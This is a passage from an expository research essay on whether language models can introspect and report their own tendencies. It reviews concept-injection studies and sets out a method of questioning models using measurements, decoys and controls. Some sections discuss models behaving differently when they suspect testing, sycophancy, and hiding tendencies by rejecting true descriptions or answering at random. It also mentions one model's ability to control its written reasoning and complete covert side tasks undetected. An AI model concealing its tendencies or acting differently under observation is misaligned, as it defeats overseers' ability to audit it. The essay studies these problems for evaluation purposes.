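| Added odd text | 55 | 17 | 28 |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model split real injections almost evenly between the two kinds of interference. Still, when it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" more often after real injections (52% of the time) than after odd text (38%). Results varied considerably between concepts, and with the other wording the model was near chance.

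Unusual text doesn't always make a model report an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with "Bread." without injecting anything, neither model reported one. A model may do so only when the text affects its activity more strongly, as a page of instructions about sushi might well do. It's also unclear how far Singh and colleagues' result applies to Claude, because they could test only open models.

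### Choosing the concept from a list

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the scripted first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so the model could rely only on traces left from processing the earlier text.

When the model was asked only whether a concept had been injected, a real injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the model was first given a document explaining how it might access its earlier states, a real injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

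In a separate test, the model was asked to give the number of the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. Probabilities for each number were calculated from the activity at a late internal layer, as if that layer were the last, and these were used in place of the model's actual answers. With the best of 24 prompts, this method picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

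They summarised the results by mutual information, which measures how much the choice reveals about the injected concept X:

I = H(X) − H(X | choice).

H(X) is the uncertainty before the model's choice is known, which is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for nine equally likely concepts. The second term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, about as much information as narrowing nine options to three. A prompt that described the injection accurately and included the document gave 1.05 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to four. This measure also counts consistent mistakes as information. If the model always chose "truth" after an injection of "bread" and never otherwise, those answers would count as much as correct ones.

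So the injected concept does affect the choice. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't require the model to recognise anything, because injecting "death" could make the model more likely to pick "death" whatever it was asked. A useful control would be to inject the concept in the same way and ask the model to pick whichever item it likes. If it picked "death" just as often, its original answer would be no evidence of introspection.

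The experiment also does not show that models are better at recognising a concept in a list than at naming it themselves, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not compare the list with an open question. The information also decreased in the last few layers, so the model's actual answers would probably have been less accurate. Lindsey used a list of ten words in another experiment, but only the grader saw it. The model named a word freely, and the grader decided which of the ten it most resembled.

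### How little a correct "yes" may contain

Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations passes a threshold. The rule might nearly always be right, but it uses a single number, which contains no information about who altered the activations, how, or with what concept. A model that accepts the statement "A researcher has injected a thought about bread" may be relying on something almost as simple.

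The same could happen with self-descriptions. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to withdraw correct answers when a user objects, and leaves it with some signal that its response to objections is unusual. It might accept both "You usually give up a correct answer when a user objects" and "You usually become sarcastic when a user objects". It would be right to accept the first, but it wouldn't know which behaviour it had learned. Decoys that describe normal behaviour wouldn't reveal this, because the model could use the same signal to reject them all.

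Noticing an injection also differs from recognising a description of one's behaviour. The injected pattern, or a trace of it, is present in the model's activity when it answers, whereas a habit of giving in to objections may leave no trace in a conversation where nobody objects. In the experiments on trained preferences, accurate reports seemed to depend on whether training had stored the preference in early enough layers. Concept injection doesn't depend on training in this way, because the researchers choose the layer.

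## How to question a model about its own tendencies

Researchers who inject a concept into a model know what it should report because they chose the concept, but someone who asks a model about its habits has to measure those habits to know the right answers. Although nobody needs a report of a tendency they have already measured, comparing the model's answers with the measurements shows how often it is right, and so how far to believe it about tendencies that nobody has measured.

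### Measure first

The questioner should measure the model's behaviour before asking about it, because someone who already knows how the model describes itself may look for behaviour that fits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) includes a simple test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In each of 52 moral dilemmas, the model says whether an act is acceptable, then answers again after the user suggests the opposite. The questioner can count how often the answer changes. The instructions also tell the model that it is taking part in a behavioural study and must not mention being an AI, so its answers might change more or less often in ordinary conversation.

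Some models suspect they are being tested even without such a hint. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently in tests, a questioner could mark an accurate description of its ordinary behaviour as wrong. Checking some of the rates against records of ordinary use would reduce this risk.

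The choice of tendencies matters too. A model can't show self-specific knowledge of a tendency that all models share. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of each behaviour was particular to one model. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each of many academic subjects. Their estimate is

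1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is particular to the model.

The share was only about 4% for the subjects a model does well in, and up to about 97% for whether it keeps to a policy while carrying out tasks. Failing to find self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it in the first case, and much stronger evidence in the second. The estimate is an upper limit, because some stable differences between models may be impossible for any model to report.

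### Candidates and decoys

The descriptions should come from people who have read the model's transcripts and from the model itself. Observers notice habits that the model never mentions. The model's open answers show which descriptions it treats as plausible, including false ones. A single answer isn't enough, since even 100 answers have about a 13% chance of missing a description that the model gives 2% of the time.

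Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how Anthropic extracted the distinct claims from each interview with the model and recorded how often each claim appeared. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) A questioner could sort self-descriptions the same way, then compare the frequent claims with the measurements and use the false ones as decoys.

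Decoys should match the accurate description in length, generality and flattery. Suppose the accurate description is "I usually withdraw a correct answer when a user objects." A decoy such as "I weigh every objection carefully and change my answer only when there is a good reason" is longer and much more flattering. Models tend to describe themselves favourably, so one might choose it even if it had some information about its real behaviour. These decoys are closer matches:

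- "I usually keep a correct answer but apologise for it when a user objects."
- "I usually repeat a correct answer without checking it when a user objects."
- "I usually ask which answer the user prefers when a user objects."

All four descriptions name a fault, in roughly the same number of words, and they are equally specific, so none is safer to accept than the others. People who haven't seen the measurements can rate how flattering and how general each description is, and the questioner can rewrite any that stand out. The questioner also has to check that each decoy is false, because a model might, for example, both withdraw its answer and ask what the user prefers.

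It is hard to match descriptions perfectly, but testing several models can cancel out the effect of any remaining differences. Suppose four models each have a different one of these habits, and the questioner shows them all the same list. Each description is accurate for one model and a decoy for the other three. If every model chose the description with the most attractive wording, all four would pick the same one and only one model would be right, which is the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

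### Asking the questions

Each set of descriptions should appear in at least four orders, so that every description occupies every position once and any preference for one position cancels out.

Each question also needs a new conversation, because a model that has just said it stands firm can match its later descriptions to that answer. Repeating a question in several new conversations shows how stable the answer is, but it doesn't increase the number of tendencies tested.

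The questioner then asks the same model which description fits AI assistants in general. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with the same behaviour. Without this comparison, the 0.24 might have looked like modest self-knowledge.

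Another model should answer the same questions about the target, and it should receive any record of the target's behaviour that the target receives. For a fair comparison, Li requires the other model to have the same resources for training and answering as the target, and access to the target's inputs and outputs. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of some of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, made better predictions than the models themselves, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

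### Twenty invented tendencies

In this invented example, a questioner has measured 20 tendencies of a model and written four descriptions of each. The model also answers open questions about the same situations. For the generic control, an answer counts as right if it matches the target's behaviour.

| Who answers, and how | Right, out of 20 | Score, corrected for guessing where needed |
|---|---|---|
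| The model, choosing a description of itself | 11 | 0.40 |
| The model, choosing a description of AI assistants in general | 9 | 0.27 |
| Another model, choosing a description of the first | 10 | 0.33 |
| The model, describing itself in its own words | 6 | 0.30 |

The model is probably not guessing, since picking at random would get 11 or more right only about 0.4% of the time. But with only 20 items, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

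The other model did almost as well as the target. If both were right about the same seven tendencies, the target was right about four that the other model got wrong, and the other model was right about three that the target got wrong. Seven disagreements can't divide more evenly than that, so the result doesn't show that the target has any special knowledge of itself. The difference between recognition (0.40) and production (0.30) is also too small to mean much.

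A standard formula gives the number of items needed to tell two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Separating 55% from 45% takes roughly 390 independent items per model. Separating 55% from 50%, the gap in the example, takes about 1,560. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same items and usually agree. If they disagree on 30% of items, for example, about 230 would separate 55% from 45%.

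Few questioners could describe 390 separate habits. They might instead ask about each of the 20 tendencies in 20 situations, such as objections in chemistry or in law. That gives 400 items, but a model that is right about objections in chemistry is probably right about them in law. If items about the same tendency have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 items provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones (400/(1 + 19 × 0.2)). Testing more models would help if the conclusion is about models of that kind rather than one particular model.

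With only 20 tendencies measured, a cautious questioner would expect the model to be right about similar, unmeasured ones a little over half the time, and the other model nearly as often. These estimates might not apply to a different kind of behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests with the exact questions, the average correlation between models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.43 for how well they did in different subjects, but only 0.06 for one set of harmful behaviours. Accurate answers about a model's own arithmetic are therefore a poor reason to believe what it says about its lying. The record is also out of date once the developer retrains the model, because the model's behaviour may have changed.

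### Descriptions nobody thought to offer

A recognition test can reveal only tendencies the questioner has thought to describe. Suppose a model keeps its answer after one objection but changes it after the third. If all the descriptions concern a single objection, the model can't choose one that matches this pattern, yet its choice may still look informative. Adding "none of these" to every list helps. The questioner can also leave the accurate description out of some lists and see whether the model then chooses "none of these".

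Offering a model a description of itself can also bias it towards agreeing. This is clearest with a leading question such as "You give way when users object, don't you?", but a list of descriptions also implies that one of them is right.

Open questions are less leading and can reveal something unexpected. A model's volunteered description of a habit is evidence for that habit only to the extent that models with the habit mention it more often than models without it. Suppose 2% of models have some unusual habit, and 10% of those mention it, compared with 1% of the models without it. A model that mentions the habit then has about a 17% chance of having it. That is enough to justify a test, though the description is still more likely to be false.

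Many open answers are uninformative in this way. In Anthropic's interviews about Mythos 5.1's circumstances, the model warned in 93.9% of its responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. In 89.8%, it said its reports were unreliable because it was poor at introspection. It also made the same substantive points as Claude Opus 5. These answers may be reasonable, but they provide little information about Mythos 5.1 in particular.

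### When a model hides a tendency

A model that hides a tendency by leaving it out of an open answer can just as easily reject a true description of it. Offering a description therefore helps when a model has trouble putting the tendency into words, but not when it is hiding it.

A model's denial alone doesn't show that it is hiding anything. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly how often they showed sycophancy or one set of harmful behaviours, the models almost always denied the behaviours. Llama 3.3 70B put its chance of abandoning a correct answer at 0%, but it gave the same figure for a capable AI assistant in general, so it may simply have been wrong about both.

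Blandfort and Pawar tried the list experiment, a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing subjects. Some people receive a list of harmless statements, and others receive the same list plus an embarrassing one. Each person says only how many are true of them, so nobody has to admit to the embarrassing behaviour, but the difference between the groups' averages shows how common it is. Where direct questions had failed to reveal the models' behaviour, the list experiment revealed nothing either, although the test was large enough to pick up information if there was any. This suggests that the models were more likely unaware of their behaviour than hiding it, but a model could also hide it by giving a false count.

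Forced-choice questions can sometimes expose concealment, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently. Clinicians use the same method to detect people who feign memory loss, who may score worse than chance. A model that guessed on 20 four-option questions would get none right only 0.3% of the time. If it did get none right, and the decoys were no more flattering than the accurate descriptions, it would probably have some information about which descriptions were accurate. But a more careful model could hide what it knows by answering at random.

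Reading a model's written reasoning may not help either. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Those tests show what the model can do when asked, but when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found no long-term strategic deception.

### Trained denial

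Training can also produce denials without any intention to conceal. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examined how 115 models from more than 25 providers talk about their preferences and experience. It used 4,595 three-turn conversations, about 40 per model. In each, the model first said what creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then wrote a response to that prompt. In the last turn, it described the quality of its thinking during the task and rated it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional".

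Another language model judged whether each answer was a denial. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first turns and denied having experience in 18.0% of last turns. Most models seldom did either, but rates varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied them in 82% to 95% of both turns, whereas Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of first turns and denied having experience in 85% of last turns.

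DeTure attributes the denials to training, partly because they cluster by provider. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare any model before and after that training. OLMo 2, which also denied in more than 80% of conversations, would be a good candidate for such a comparison because its developer has published versions from several stages of training.

The study can't show that the denials are false either. DeTure argues that models contradict themselves when they deny having preferences and then choose a prompt, but a model can choose one because the user asked it to. DeTure also describes models that deny experience as still drawn to themes of consciousness, but conversations that began with a denial produced a prompt on those themes 30.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the others. DeTure hypothesises more broadly that training a model to deny experience makes its other self-reports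 less reliable, but leaves this for future experiments to test.

When the first turn of a conversation contained a denial, the last turn did too 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% in other conversations. These figures combine all the models, and those that nearly always deny would produce the same pattern even if their first answers had no influence on their last ones. The figures therefore don't establish that it is better to ask each question in a new conversation.

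Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that a model's denials of consciousness are suspect if developers trained it to make them. Retraining it to claim consciousness or express uncertainty wouldn't help, because those statements would be suspect too. He calls this the credibility trap. Researchers can avoid it when they ask about behavioural tendencies, which they can measure directly, but no comparable measurement exists for experience.

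### Interviews in system cards

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic questions models at length, mostly about their circumstances rather than their behavioural tendencies. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 interview Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each of 41 opening questions, which covered subjects such as consciousness, autonomy and the retirement of old models. The interviewer varied its style, persona and follow-up questions. Mythos 5.1 also rated its feelings about potentially negative subjects from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), averaging 4.41.

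Anthropic checked suggestibility by telling some interviewers to lead the model positively and others to lead it negatively. The ratings differed by an average of 0.69 on a seven-point scale, and Anthropic calls the model robust to leading interviewers. The shift is small, but larger than the differences between models that the card reports. Opus 5 averaged 4.66 and Opus 4.8 averaged 4.38, so a slight change in the interviewer's manner could affect the ratings more than the change of model.

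Another language model rated the consistency of Mythos 5.1's positions across interviews at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. Consistency is useful, but it can't show that an answer is accurate, because a model trained to give one stock answer would be very consistent even if that answer were wrong.

Background information can also change the answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 internal documents and a draft of the card in three further interviews, and the model put the probability that it deserved moral consideration at 25% to 35%. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz describes a larger effect from an earlier card. Opus 5's estimate fell from 41% to between 15% and 35% once it had such documents. He suspects that the documents pushed the model towards a lower figure, but they may also have given it better reasons, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

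Anthropic also questioned versions of Mythos 5.1 at regular intervals during the later stages of training. It asked 41 fixed questions, both one at a time and as a continuous interview, and found that the model's views settled early and stayed stable. Asking similar questions about behavioural tendencies, while also measuring the behaviour, would show whether training had changed the model's description of its behaviour, the behaviour itself or both.

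In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned how to answer them, and says that Anthropic is investigating. Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5.1's frequent warnings about its training come from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the model may have read discussions of the problem. The model objected in all three interviews in which Anthropic showed it a draft of this argument.

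An internal measurement could provide a check that doesn't depend on what the model says. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic supplemented interviews with emotion probes, which are small programs trained to recognise emotional states from a model's internal activity. But Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that probes for whether a state is positive or negative are themselves interpretations, because researchers have no objective signal to calibrate them against. Agreement between a probe and an interview is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a self-description and a count of the model's actions.

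### What to do with the answers

Answers to open-ended questions are most useful as a source of hypotheses. An auditor can easily collect hundreds of them, discard the claims that other models make equally often, and test the rest. A surprising answer is worth testing even if the model is usually wrong, provided that the test is easy to run or the behaviour would be serious. The auditor learns much less when a model doesn't mention a habit, because the model may not know about it, may not have thought of it, or may be hiding it.

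Asking a model to choose between matched descriptions of itself can supplement behavioural tests once auditors know how often it has chosen correctly on similar tendencies. If a model that chooses correctly 55% of the time picks "I become less careful in long tasks", the auditor might test long tasks sooner. But it would be a mistake to skip the test if the model picks "I stay careful in long tasks". A false reassurance could let a harmful habit go undetected, which is worse than wasting some testing time on a false admission.

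A model's self-report can count as evidence in its own right if the model has reliably given correct answers about tendencies reserved for a final test, and other models with the same information have not. It counts only for similar behaviour in the same version of the model, and only where the model has no evident incentive to misreport. If the other models do equally well, the self-report may still be accurate, but the questioner could have asked them instead.

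Reports on some internal states can meet a stricter standard. Geiping trained models to report facts such as which of their specialised subnetworks had ranked highest for a given word. One of these models has 256 such subnetworks in each layer, so a guess is almost always wrong. Anyone with access to the model's computations can check the answer. Training on questions with checkable answers might also improve reports that nobody can check, but a good score on the checkable questions doesn't establish that.
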